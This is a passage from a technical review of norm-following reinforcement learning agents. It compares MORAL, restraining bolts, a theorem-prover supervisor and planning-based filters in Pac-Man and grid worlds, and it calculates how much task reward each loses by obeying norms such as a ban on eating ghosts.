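A year later, *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that searches for a single point on the hull. It also learns norm rewards from demonstrations, but it doesn't need a fixed weight. During training, a judge repeatedly picks the better of two recorded episodes, and the method updates its estimate of the weights from each choice. In these experiments, a program following a fixed rule replaced the human judge.

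In the Emergency task, the agent shares a 6 × 6 grid with six lost people and has 75 steps. Each step in the corner with the fire extinguisher earns 0.1 points. The rule for answering queries favours the episode with more people saved and uses time at the extinguisher only to break ties. To check the result, the researchers also trained agents at a range of fixed weights and plotted people saved against performance on the extinguisher task. MORAL moved towards the end of this trade-off curve where everyone survives. After 10 queries it consistently saved all the people but spent less time at the extinguisher than it could have, a case of over-compliance. By 25 queries it had recovered much of that time.

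The final agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. The researchers left out the part of the hull where the task reward dominates, because the policies there reduce to a single trivial solution, so the task reward lost to compliance has to be estimated. An agent that ignored the people would start about five moves from the extinguisher on average and could spend roughly 70 steps there. Saving nearly everyone therefore takes away about 30 of those steps, or a little over 40 per cent of the task reward.

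Poor training can increase that figure. Peschl and colleagues trained a second agent with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP), which learns a single reward function from comparisons alone. After 1,000 comparisons, the agent saved 5.62 people and spent about 12 steps at the extinguisher. Measured against the same 70 steps, it lost about 58, nearly twice as many as the MORAL agent, although it saved no more people. At least 28 of those lost steps are due to the training. Comparing the two agents favours MORAL, because the DRLHP agent never received the task reward directly and had to infer both goals from the comparisons.

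The Delivery task has more goals than the agent has time for. On a 16 × 16 grid, the agent has 50 steps to deliver packages to 12 places, and it can also help 12 people and clean 12 dirty tiles. The grid also has eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. Only deliveries earn task reward. The norm rewards come from two sets of demonstrations, one of helping and one of cleaning, and both demonstrators tried to avoid the vases. Peschl and colleagues trained a separate agent for every combination of priorities from 1 to 3 for delivering, helping and cleaning, and plotted the three totals against each other in pairs.

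Most of the resulting policies did not dominate one another, and they covered a wide range of trade-offs. The agents also delivered, helped and cleaned in nearly the requested proportions. Neither finding proves that the agents reached the true frontier. An agent that completes one of each task matches equal priorities as well as one that completes five of each, and a set of poorly trained agents can also contain no dominated members. Frontiers for text adventures, which measure harmful acts instead of violations, also depend on training.

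Human judges would be less consistent than the program that answered the queries, so Peschl and colleagues also replaced some of its answers with random ones. When each answer had a 10 per cent chance of being random, the agents strayed much further from the requested proportions, though raising that chance further made less difference. MORAL normally picks the pairs of episodes whose comparison will narrow down the weights the most. Agents trained on pairs picked this way, with 30 per cent random answers, still matched the priorities slightly better than agents trained on randomly chosen pairs with no random answers. The researchers acknowledge that random noise only approximates human error.

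The vases add a norm that the agent can follow just by not stepping on certain squares. Agents broke more vases when delivery had a higher priority, because the delivery reward ignores vases. At some settings, however, the agent avoided the vases and still delivered what the researchers considered an adequate number of packages. In another test, Peschl and colleagues removed the delivery reward and answered every query in favour of the episode with more broken vases. The number of broken vases still fell, because both learned rewards discouraged breaking vases and the method only combines rewards with weights of zero or more. No answers to the queries could therefore make the combined reward favour breaking vases.

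## Pac-Man when eating ghosts is forbidden

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues introduced the ban on eating ghosts as a test for norm-following agents in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018). They published a shorter version as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). They chose the ban only to demonstrate their method, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) has to presume that Pac-Man is ethical simply because it doesn't eat ghosts. The ban is still useful for measuring how much reward an agent loses by following a norm, because an agent that is good at eating ghosts earns a large share of its points that way.

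### The first measurements

Noothigattu and colleagues used a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts. They reported a maximum possible score of 2,170 points, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. They trained a reward-seeking policy on the game's own points and a norm-following policy on a reward function inferred from 100 recorded games in which the player avoided eating ghosts.

Over 100 test games, the reward-seeking policy averaged 1,675.86 points. The norm-following policy averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or three in total. Following the norm therefore lowered the average score by 407 points, or 24 per cent.

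A third program, the orchestrator, decides at each step which of the two policies controls Pac-Man. A setting, λ, determines how much weight the orchestrator gives to the norm. The reward-seeking policy is always in control at λ = 0, and the norm-following policy is at λ = 1. The researchers trained the orchestrator at a range of λ values and tested each for 100 games. Ghost-eating fell abruptly as λ rose. The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22.

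A jump like this is what one would expect when every violation earns about the same amount. Rescaled to the size of the game's own rewards, the inferred reward function subtracts about 930 points per ghost. At the tipping point, the orchestrator gives the norm reward a little over a quarter of the weight of the task reward, so each ghost costs the agent the equivalent of 255 to 262 points. That is somewhat more than the 200 points a ghost earns. (This is arithmetic from the published weights, and only a rough guide, because the orchestrator also considers the long-term value of each position.)

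At moderate settings above the tipping point, the orchestrator used the norm-following policy only while a ghost was scared and the reward-seeking policy the rest of the time. This let it play for points whenever it couldn't break the norm, since Pac-Man can eat only scared ghosts. But switching could add few points, because the norm-following policy already averaged within 102 points of the most it could earn without eating ghosts.

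### A ban on eating any ghost

Neufeld and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with deep reinforcement learning, in the 55-pellet maze, which is 5 by 18 squares and smaller than the 2018 maze. They trained DQN and PPO agents on 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food, along with signals that track the state of each norm. Every average in the table covers 200,000 games, 10,000 for each of 20 policies. Each loss is calculated from those averages by comparing an agent with the baseline that uses the same algorithm.

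| Norm | Algorithm | Task reward | Loss | Violations per game (baseline's in brackets) | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 1,490.06 | – | – | 84.2% |
| None | PPO | 1,498.44 | – | – | 85.2% |
| Vegan | DQN | 868.94 | 621.12 (41.7%) | 0.0089 (3.71) | 93.1% |
| Vegan | PPO | 838.69 | 659.75 (44.0%) | 0.0048 (3.64) | 89.2% |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 1,213.73 | 276.33 (18.5%) | 0.0528 (1.85) | 89.9% |
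| Vegetarian | PPO | 963.06 | 535.38 (35.7%) | 0.0238 (1.82) | 87.7% |
| Hungry | DQN | 1,438.23 | 51.83 (3.5%) | 0.1205 (0.65) | 82.4% |
| Hungry | PPO | 1,441.45 | 56.99 (3.8%) | 0.0563 (0.73) | 83.2% |

The DQN agents' task reward fell by 42 per cent under the vegan norm, which forbids eating ghosts. They ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games with the norm, compared with an average of 3.71 of the four available per game without it.

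Most of this loss comes from the rules of the game. The ban makes the 800 points for eating ghosts unavailable, which lowers the maximum score from 1,795 to 995. The table below uses these maxima in place of J\* and J\*<sub>N</sub> and splits the measured loss into the same three terms as before, again subtracting the baseline's shortfall. This split is also calculated here rather than reported in the papers.

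| Agents | Measured loss | Lowering of the maximum | Vegan agent's shortfall | Baseline's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Neufeld and colleagues | 621 | 800 | 126 | 305 |
| PPO, Neufeld and colleagues | 660 | 800 | 156 | 297 |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | 407 | 800 | 101 | 494 |

In every row, the compliant agent earns a larger share of the points available to it than the baseline does. The vegan DQN agents earned 87 per cent of the 995 points available to them, and the DQN baselines earned 83 per cent of the 1,795 available to them. For PPO, the difference is less than one percentage point.

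These figures don't show that the vegan agents learned their task better, because both maxima assume perfect luck. To score 1,795, Pac-Man has to eat both ghosts twice without an extra step, so the ghosts have to wander into its path at the right moments, whereas a score of 995 only requires them to stay out of the way. Luck can matter a lot. The reward-seeking policy from 2018 averaged 494 points below the maximum, but its best game reached 2,144, which was 26 below.

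The split also helps explain why the same ban reduced scores by 24 per cent in 2018 and 42 per cent in 2026. The ban lowered the maximum score by 800 points in both mazes, but the DQN agents lost 214 points more than the earlier agent. About 189 of those 214 points arise because the 2018 baseline was further below its maximum, which left fewer points to lose.

The vegan DQN agents lost about 741 points by not eating ghosts. They recovered about 89 points by winning more games, assuming every game they didn't win ended in a collision, which is worth 1,000 points less than a win. They recovered another 30 points by eating more food or taking fewer steps. The vegan PPO agents lost 728 points by not eating ghosts, but recovered 41 by winning more often and 27 on food and steps. The vegan agents probably won more often because they didn't risk chasing scared ghosts, which may recover before Pac-Man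 reaches them.

The DQN agents lost an average of 168 points for each ghost they stopped eating. This is less than the 200 points a ghost earns because following the norm improved the rest of their play.

### Permission to eat the blue ghost

The vegetarian norm keeps the ban but explicitly permits Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. Only the orange ghost is then off limits, and the maximum score rises to 1,395.

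When allowed to eat blue ghosts, the DQN agents ate 1.90 per game, slightly more than the 1.85 their baseline ate, and almost no orange ones. Their loss fell to 276 points, 345 fewer than under the vegan norm.

The PPO agents gained only 124 points from the same permission. They ate 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 for their baseline, a drop of about 60 per cent. This over-compliance accounts for about 217 of the 535 points the PPO agents lost. If they had eaten as many blue ghosts as their baseline and played the same otherwise, they would have lost about 21 per cent instead of 36, close to the DQN agents' loss.

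Neufeld and colleagues think that PPO probably had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart. An agent that can't tell which ghost it is chasing has to avoid both or risk eating the wrong one. A further experiment supports this explanation. When another norm required the PPO agents to eat a ghost early in the game, they ate 1.79 blue ghosts per game but also 0.40 orange ones. They seem to have switched from avoiding both ghosts to eating both.

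The vegetarian penalty may also have contributed, because the researchers chose it by testing DQN agents and then reused it for PPO. A separate search for PPO might have found a penalty at which its agents ate more of the permitted ghosts.

The PPO agents broke the vegetarian norm less than half as often as the DQN agents, 0.024 times per game compared with 0.053. But they also earned 251 fewer points per game, which violation counts alone would not show. They lost about 8,600 points for each additional violation avoided. Even with the largest penalty in the researchers' search, 5,000 points per violation, the DQN agents' behaviour would have the higher score after penalties.

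### An obligation to eat a ghost early

The hungry norm obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The baselines ate nearly four ghosts per game but usually started too late, with DQN missing the deadline in 65 per cent of games and PPO in 73 per cent. Training with the norm reduced these rates to 12 per cent for DQN and 6 per cent for PPO.

Obeying this norm reduced task reward by less than 4 per cent. The norm requires something that already earns points, so it only affects when Pac-Man has to collect them. The agent may have to head for a power pellet before it has cleared the nearby food, or lose 1 point per step while it waits for a ghost to come within reach.

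The share of games won fell by about 2 percentage points with both algorithms, which accounts for 17 of the 52 points lost with DQN and 20 of the 57 lost with PPO. The rest could come from extra steps, less food or fewer ghosts, but the loss can't be divided further because the results don't include the number of ghosts these agents ate. The main results also give averages without their spread across the 20 policies, so the loss could partly reflect chance differences in training, although this is somewhat less likely because two different algorithms lost nearly the same amount.

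The small loss of reward also depends on the agents still missing the deadline in some games. An agent that always met the deadline might have to wait longer for ghosts that happened to be far away.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 penalty settings for each set of norms. For the vegan norm, larger penalties reduced both the number of ghosts eaten and the score, until both levelled off. Beyond that point, the agents almost never ate ghosts, and the researchers judged that the score was about as high as that degree of compliance allowed.

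They chose a penalty of 1,637 points per ghost, about eight times the reward for eating one and nearly ten times the average of 168 points that the DQN agents gave up per ghost. Such a large penalty might have led the agents to avoid power pellets so that they never bumped into a scared ghost by accident. The plateau suggests that this did not happen much, since the score would otherwise have kept falling as the penalty grew.

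A search program chose the settings, using the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. It ranked them by the combined score for task reward and compliance, which for a single norm is

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average task reward}}{1795} + 10\left(1 - \frac{\text{average violations}}{\text{maximum violations}}\right)$$

The formula gives far more weight to compliance than to task reward. If Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts, eating one fewer adds 2.5 to the combined score, while raising task reward from 0 to 1,795 points adds only 1. Avoiding a ghost is therefore worth 4,488 points of task reward, about 22 times what eating it would earn.

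The reported costs therefore describe agents that the researchers selected for near-perfect compliance. With a small enough factor in place of 10, the search would have favoured agents that eat ghosts, because the points they earn would outweigh the violations. The DQN baseline and the vegan DQN agents would have equal combined scores under the same formula at a factor of about 0.37.

With several norms, each norm's factor depends on its priority, so the choice of numbers also affects which norm an agent breaks when it can't follow them all.

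### Learning from images

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game instead of a list of features. They converted the images to greyscale, shrank them to a third of their height and width, and gave the network two consecutive frames at a time so that it could detect movement. The network still received the state of each norm directly.

| Norm | Task reward | Loss | Violations per game | Games won |
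|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,497.14 | – | – | 83.8% |
| Vegan | 837.36 | 659.78 (44.1%) | 0.0009 | 88.1% |
| Vegetarian | 1,176.13 | 321.01 (21.4%) | 0.1005 | 89.8% |
| Hungry, average | 1,260.48 | 236.66 (15.8%) | 0.1386 | 65.2% |
| Hungry, best run | 1,500.26 | none | 0.0740 | 85.8% |

The vegan result is close to that of the agents trained on features, with a slightly larger loss and even fewer ghosts eaten. Under the vegetarian norm, the agents ate about twice as many of the forbidden orange ghosts as the DQN agents trained on features, and fewer of the permitted blue ghosts (1.58 per game compared with 1.90). The researchers attribute the extra violations to the ghosts' colours, which become very pale shades of orange and blue when the ghosts are scared. Difficulty telling the ghosts apart can therefore increase both violations and over-compliance.

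The hungry norm reduced reward by about four times as much as it did with features. Most of this loss is probably due to poor training. The agents won 65 per cent of their games, compared with 84 per cent for the baseline, and this drop in wins accounts for about 186 of the 237 points lost. The best run, which lost no reward compared with the average baseline, won 86 per cent of its games and missed the deadline in only 7 per cent.

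The best run doesn't prove that agents can follow the norm without losing reward, because it should be compared with the best baseline run, which the results do not include. The researchers left out the sets of norms that combine the deadline with a ban on eating ghosts, because training on images failed to produce good policies for them. They suspect that the agent struggles to connect a penalty at 100 points with its failure to eat a ghost much earlier.

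### Other methods and larger mazes

Neufeld and colleagues compare their agents with two methods that use planning to avoid violations. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained policy unchanged and use a logic program to plan the next few moves during play. The plan avoids violations where possible and otherwise stays close to the trained policy. Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, build this kind of planning into deep reinforcement learning. The table shows the average number of violations per game.

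| Method | Vegan: task reward | Vegan: violations | Vegetarian: task reward | Vegetarian: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 868.94 | 0.009 | 1,213.73 | 0.053 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 838.69 | 0.005 | 963.06 | 0.024 |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | 824.84 | 0.06 | 1,139.45 | 0.03 |
| Adam and Eiter | 792.63 | 0.19 | 899.71 | 0.05 |

Under the vegan norm, both restraining-bolt agents earned more than the planning agents and ate fewer ghosts. But the choice of method had a fairly small effect on the score, since the highest and lowest scores were only 76 points apart, while the ban lowers the maximum score by 800 points.

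The vegetarian results are less one-sided. The DQN agents earned the most points, but the agents of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues broke the norm less often. These agents also earned 176 more points than the PPO agents, which committed only 0.006 fewer violations per game. The restraining-bolt agents had more training data, but planning makes each training step slower and requires a model of the game. The comparison leaves out baselines for the two planning methods, so it ranks the agents by final score but not by how much reward each method gave up.

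The researchers also point out that their vegan agents ate fewer ghosts than agents in earlier work, even though ghosts are harder to avoid in the smaller maze. The earlier averages include 0.03 ghosts per game from 2018, and 0.02 and 0.04 for agents with a normative supervisor. The 2018 figure comes from three ghosts in 100 games, too few for a precise comparison. If accidents are independent, an agent whose true average is 0.009 ghosts per game would still eat three or more in about one of every 16 sets of 100 games.

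Adam and Eiter tested their own method in two larger mazes, with 1,000 games for each of eight planning settings. The vegan norm lowered scores by a much smaller percentage there. In a maze of 20 by 11 squares with two ghosts, the baseline averaged 1,559 points and the best-scoring vegan setting 1,262, a loss of 19 per cent. In a maze of 28 by 27 squares with four ghosts, the averages were 2,581 and 2,212, a loss of 14 per cent.

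The share of points each baseline earned from ghosts explains most of the difference. Ghosts supplied about half of the DQN baseline's reward in the small maze, 21 per cent in the medium one and 18 per cent in the large one. In all three, the vegan agents lost 80 to 90 per cent of the points that the baseline earned from ghosts. The number of ghosts a baseline eats is therefore a good first estimate of how much reward the ban will take away, at least for agents that play the rest of the game well.

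The effect of compliance on the win rate depended on the program's settings. With the best-scoring settings, the win rate rose from 92 to 95 per cent in the medium maze and from 81 to 88 per cent in the large one. When the program planned only one move ahead in the large maze, the win rate fell to between 76 and 78 per cent.

Adam and Eiter also tested a baseline agent that could not see whether a ghost was scared. It almost never broke the norms, because it could not tell when a ghost was safe to eat, and adding the planner reduced its violations only slightly. A ban on eating ghosts can lower this agent's score very little, since it already earned almost no points from eating them.

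## Blocking forbidden actions compared with training against them

The Pac-Man agents with restraining bolts learned during training to leave ghosts alone. An agent with a run-time filter never learns about the norm, so it can't take the norm into account when it plans.

### How the normative supervisor works

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), placed a filter, the supervisor, between the part of the program that reads the game state and the policy that chooses a move. At every step, the supervisor receives the current state and the possible moves (north, south, east, west and stop). It turns the relevant parts of the state into logical facts, for example that Pac-Man is at (2, 3), the ghost is at (2, 4) and the ghost is scared. It leaves out walls and food because the norm doesn't mention them.

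The norm forbids eating a ghost. Pac-Man has no "eat" action, so further rules define which moves count as eating. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and at most one square away from the square Pac-Man would enter. The definition is deliberately cautious because Pac-Man doesn't know where the ghost will go next, so any move that could reasonably end in eating it counts as a violation.

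The supervisor passes the facts and rules to SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. Rules in this logic can have exceptions, so a prohibition holds only if an applicable rule supports it and no opposing rule overrides it. In the example, the norm forbids moving north. It also forbids stopping, because the ghost is next to Pac-Man and could walk into him. The other three moves would put Pac-Man two squares from the ghost's current position, so they remain permitted, and the policy picks the one with the highest Q-value.

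If the norms forbid every move, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. For each move, it assumes the move is obligatory, runs the prover again, and computes a score, which is the number of rules that apply minus the number this assumption defeats. It returns the highest-scoring move to the policy, which chooses if several tie.

This happens in Pac-Man when scared ghosts close in from both sides or one of them corners him. The supervisor also misses one kind of violation, which occurs when Pac-Man reaches a power pellet and a ghost at the same moment. The ghost isn't scared until he has eaten the pellet, so the rule doesn't apply in time. The supervisor saves a report of every violation, and the researchers used these reports to identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They then added a norm that steers him away from those places when a ghost is near.

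### The first results

Neufeld and colleagues ran each test of the supervisor for 100 games in the 97-pellet maze from 2018. The "hungry" policy had learned to eat scared ghosts. The training for the "safe" policy didn't distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so that policy avoided both. In these tests, the vegetarian norm forbids eating the blue ghost and allows eating the orange one.

| Policy and norm | Task reward | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
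|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no filter | 1,503.5 | 87% | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Hungry, vegan | 1,211.67 | 92% | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 1,413.8 | 94% | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian, avoiding the four places | 1,336.2 | 87% | 0.00 / 0.88 |
| Safe, no filter | 1,189.4 | 88% | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Safe, vegan | 1,193.39 | 89% | 0.01 / 0.02 |

The vegan filter lowered the hungry policy's reward by 292 points, or 19 per cent. With the filter, the policy ate 1.70 fewer ghosts per game, which lowered its reward by 340 points, and won five more games in a hundred, which raised it by about 50. These two changes explain the loss to within 2 points, so the cautious definition of eating apparently caused little further loss.

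The researchers concluded that the supervisor did not harm Pac-Man's performance. This is true of the safe policy, but that policy earned almost nothing from ghosts even without the supervisor. The supervisor did not reduce the hungry policy's win rate, but it lowered its score.

Avoiding the four places removed the one remaining violation of the vegetarian norm in 100 games. The average score was 78 points lower, mainly because Pac-Man won seven fewer games. If the whole difference is real, the agent gave up about 7,800 points per violation avoided. However, a difference of seven wins in 100 games could easily be luck.

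### The small maze

Neufeld later used the supervisor both as a filter and as a source of penalties. During training, the prover checks whether the norms forbid the agent's chosen action, and the agent receives a penalty if they do. The filter and the penalties use the same rules, so comparing them shows the effect of learning about the norm in advance.

The small maze has 15 squares, one ghost and one power pellet. Neufeld trained the agents for 9,000 games and tested them for 1,000. The last three columns below are calculated from the published averages, using 200 points per ghost and 1,000 points for the difference between a win and a loss. The remainder is assigned to food and steps.

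| Agent | Task reward | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game | Change from ghosts | Change from wins | Food and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 441.71 | 68.5% | 0.851 | – | – | – |
| Penalty training | 433.74 | 82.0% | 0.142 | −142 | +135 | −1 |
| Filter on the plain agent | 25.22 | 46.6% | 0.000 | −170 | −219 | −27 |
| Penalty training and filter | 448.23 | 86.3% | 0.001 | −170 | +178 | −1 |

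Penalty training reduced the reward by only 8 points, or 2 per cent, although the agent ate 83 per cent fewer ghosts. Hunting is risky on such a small grid, and the plain agent lost nearly a third of its games. Eating a ghost earns as much reward as raising the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The plain agent gained about that much from ghosts but gave up nearly as much in lost games. Hunting the ghost and avoiding it therefore produced almost the same total, so ruling out hunting took away very little reward.

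The 8 points could also be luck, since an average over 1,000 of these games can easily vary by 10 to 15 points by chance. So could the 6.5 points by which the agent with both penalties and filter beat the plain one. Any real difference would mean that the plain agent hadn't fully learned the game.

The penalty-trained agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. The filter prevented all but one of these violations and the win rate rose, so the agent could have avoided them without winning fewer games. They were probably mistakes left over from training. Pac-Man hit the remaining ghost just as he ate the power pellet.

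On the plain agent, the filter prevented every violation but removed 94 per cent of the reward. Lost games account for more than half of the 416-point drop. The courier from the earlier example shows how this can happen. Its Q-values still favour the garden route, so it walks to the gate, where the filter stops it. It steps back, but the step towards the gate again has the highest Q-value, so it would go back and forth until the episode ended. A courier trained with the norm would take the long way round and earn 34 points.

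Something similar probably happened to Pac-Man. The plain agent has learned that eating a scared ghost earns 200 points, so it heads for one. The filter blocks the last step, and the agent's next choice is likely to keep it nearby. When the ghost recovers, Pac-Man is close to it with little room to escape. The filter also forces the agent into moves it seldom made in training, whose Q-values may be poor estimates.

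### The large maze

The larger maze has two ghosts and too many states for a table of Q-values. Neufeld therefore estimated each Q-value as a weighted sum of a few features of the game, such as the number of ghosts within one step. The agents trained for 300 games and played 1,000 test games. The strict-priority agent stood still, so the comparison does not include it.

| Agent | Task reward | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game | Change from ghosts | Change from wins | Food and steps |
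|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,545.91 | 90.8% | 1.669 | – | – | – |
| Penalty training | 1,228.40 | 91.9% | 0.034 | −327 | +11 | −2 |
| Filter on the plain agent | 1,216.41 | 91.1% | 0.043 | −325 | +3 | −7 |
| Penalty training and filter | 1,204.47 | 90.4% | 0.021 | −330 | −4 | −8 |

All three methods reduced the reward by 21 or 22 per cent, almost entirely because Pac-Man ate fewer ghosts. The plain agent already won 91 per cent of its games, so avoiding ghosts could add few wins to make up for the lost points.

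The filter did no particular harm here. Pac-Man has more room to escape a recovering ghost, and he spends more of the game far from any ghost, where the filter has nothing to block. The way the agent stores its Q-values may also help, because every training step adjusts the same few weights, giving the agent reasonable estimates even for moves it rarely makes. The maze and the learning method changed together, so we can't tell from these results which mattered more.

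In 1,000 games, the penalty-trained agent ate 34 ghosts and the filtered plain agent ate 43. Neufeld attributes the difference to foresight, because a trained agent can learn to avoid places where two scared ghosts might trap it. The evidence for this is weak, since a gap of nine ghosts could be due to chance. Also, 41 of the filtered agent's 43 ghosts were orange, and being trapped between an orange ghost and a blue one doesn't obviously explain that imbalance.

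Using both methods together resulted in the fewest violations, 21, and Neufeld judges the combination the most effective. It also had the lowest score in this maze, although its 24-point difference from penalty training alone may be due to chance.

### Adding a permission

Neufeld then gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost. In the small maze, where the only ghost is blue, the penalty-trained agents went back to playing exactly like the plain agent and scored the same 441.71.

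In the large maze, the penalty-trained agent rarely used the permission to eat blue ghosts. It ate 0.018 of them per game and scored 1,226 points, almost the same as under the full ban. Its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour, so it couldn't learn to treat blue and orange ghosts differently. The filter reads the colours separately from the agent's features, so it applied the permission at once. With the filter, the plain agent ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones, and scored 1,351 points.

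Neufeld then gave the penalty-trained agent separate features for the two ghosts. It scored 1,424 points, 198 more than before. The earlier agent had lost those points by over-complying because it lacked colour information, much as the PPO agents over-complied in 2026. The improved agent also beat the filtered one by 73 points, mostly because it won 94 per cent of its games and the filtered agent won 89 per cent. But it still ate 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games, while the filtered agent ate none.

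### Repairing a finished policy

Adam and Eiter make the filter account for some future consequences without retraining the agent. Their program uses answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes facts, rules and constraints, and a solver finds sets of conclusions that satisfy them. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP* had already used answer-set programming to filter Pac-Man's moves.

At each step, Adam and Eiter's program generates possible sequences of moves within a certain radius of the agent. It tests each sequence against every way the ghosts could move in that time, because a plan isn't safe if it avoids a violation only when the ghosts move a certain way. The solver penalizes early violations more heavily than later ones. The agent makes the first move of the chosen plan, and then the program plans again. The program stays close to the trained policy's ranking of moves to try to preserve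 reward, but a ranking doesn't show whether the second-best move is slightly worse or disastrous.

Adam and Eiter point out that the normative supervisor amounts to their program with a look-ahead of one move. Their tests with longer plans therefore measure how much less reward the agent loses when it plans further ahead. The table shows the vegan results for a radius of five squares, with 1,000 games per setting.

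| Moves planned ahead | Medium maze: task reward | Loss | Games won | Large maze: task reward | Loss | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,559 | – | 92% | 2,581 | – | 81% |
| 1 | 1,209 | 350 (22%) | 91% | 2,023 | 558 (22%) | 78% |
| 2 | 1,236 | 323 (21%) | 93% | 2,126 | 455 (18%) | 83% |
| 4 | 1,262 | 297 (19%) | 95% | 2,156 | 425 (16%) | 85% |
| 6 | 1,257 | 302 (19%) | 95% | 2,212 | 369 (14%) | 88% |

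In the large maze, planning six moves ahead instead of one saved 189 points, about a third of the loss. Roughly 100 of these points come from extra wins. Most of the rest must come from food and steps, since Pac-Man ate fewer ghosts, 0.03 per game instead of 0.09. In the medium maze, planning ahead saved about 50 points, and planning more than four moves ahead saved no more. Longer planning also helps only if the agent can see far enough. With a view radius of three squares in the large maze, planning six moves ahead earned no more points than planning four.

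Under the vegetarian norm in the medium maze, how far the agent looked ahead made little difference to its score. Looking one move ahead earned 1,362 points, and the best setting earned 1,364. This norm allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, so he had a permitted way out when the two ghosts trapped him. Planning ahead helps most when an early move can lead the agent into a position with no good options.

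Adam and Eiter also tested their program in a garden game, in which an agent crosses a 100 by 100 grid and kills any plant it steps on. The original policy killed 11.2 plants per trip. Looking one move ahead reduced this to 6.0, and looking six moves ahead to 2.7. The published results don't include trip lengths, so they don't show how much reward the agent lost by taking detours. The program penalizes plans that return to an earlier position, which helps prevent the back-and-forth that would trap the courier.

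A third test used a network router that stores copies of popular files. One norm forbade keeping news items too long, and another forbade deleting government content too soon. The original policy was a fixed rule for discarding the least recently used files, not a trained agent. Across five scenarios, the program reduced violations from 5,577 to 458, while the requests the router could answer from its store fell from 25 to 24. With so few successful requests, this is weak evidence about the typical loss.

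Neufeld and colleagues give no baselines for the repaired policies or for Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' agents, which have the repairs built in, so the losses in the 55-pellet maze are estimates. These estimates assume that both started from agents as good as the DQN baseline, which averaged 1,490 points. Under the vegan norm, the estimated loss is about 45 per cent of reward for the agents with built-in repairs and about 47 per cent for the repaired policies. Under the vegetarian norm, the estimates are about 24 and 40 per cent. Much of the difference under the vegetarian norm comes from lost games, since the repaired policies won only 74 per cent of their games and the agents with built-in repairs won 88 per cent.

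### Guarantees and foresight

The argument for filtering is that training can't guarantee an agent will follow the norms. A penalty discourages violations, but the agent may still commit them if it learned badly or the penalty was too small. The supervisor blocks every move that its rules identify as forbidden whenever a permitted one exists, even if the agent's policy is poor. It can also show which rule led to each decision. But its guarantee covers only the next move and depends on the rules and facts being right, as the accidents with power pellets show.

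The case for training is that the agent can choose a compliant route from the start. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose road runs through private property. If a filter stops the car at the boundary, the car has to turn back, whereas a car that had learned the norm would have taken another road. Neufeld adds that a filtered policy is no longer optimal, because the agent learned it when every action was available.

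Planning several moves ahead recovers some of this foresight, but it requires a model of the environment. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the two planning methods also handle only norms that apply continuously, such as never eating a ghost, and not obligations with a deadline. The supervisor needs only a description of the current state. Running a theorem prover at every step is slow, so Neufeld's 2024 paper proposes replacing it with a precomputed "normative filter".

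Designers can combine the two methods. The supervisor in *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) can block actions, add penalties during training, or do both. A filter is most useful on its own when the norms change, because agents with restraining bolts need retraining after every change (AIhub, 2025). Adam and Eiter imagine a self-driving car that obeys every traffic law but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. They suggest repairing its policy immediately and using the repaired policy until a retrained one is ready.

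## Merchant experiments, conflicting norms and strict priority

Pac-Man can obey a ban on eating ghosts and still finish the maze, though he scores fewer points. Other norms block every route to the goal, or conflict with each other so the agent must break one to obey another. Researchers have studied such norms in the Travelling Merchant world and in Pac-Man.

### The Travelling Merchant

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the merchant while examining whether safe reinforcement learning methods, which express constraints in temporal logic, can also enforce norms. They adapted the merchant's world from a resource-gathering game in Barrett and Narayanan's 2008 paper on convex hull value iteration.

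The merchant carries wood and ore across the map to the market, and loses points if it unloads them anywhere else. When bandits attack, it can end the attack by fighting, which lets it keep its goods, or by unloading them. It can also try to escape, but in the experiments with restraining bolts this always fails. A merchant with no norms takes the route with the most resources and fights the bandits when they attack.

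Three later papers imposed norms on this merchant, but none gives its task reward as a number. The 2024 paper on restraining bolts by Neufeld and colleagues shows only the routes that the trained merchant takes, which show what it gave up but not how many points that was worth. Neufeld's 2024 journal article also shows only the routes, and its only measurements are computing times. The 2025 paper by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan that introduced ordered restraining bolts plots the average task reward over 50 episodes but does not list the values.

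| Norms | What the merchant does | Penalties set by hand, 2024 | Smallest sufficient weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
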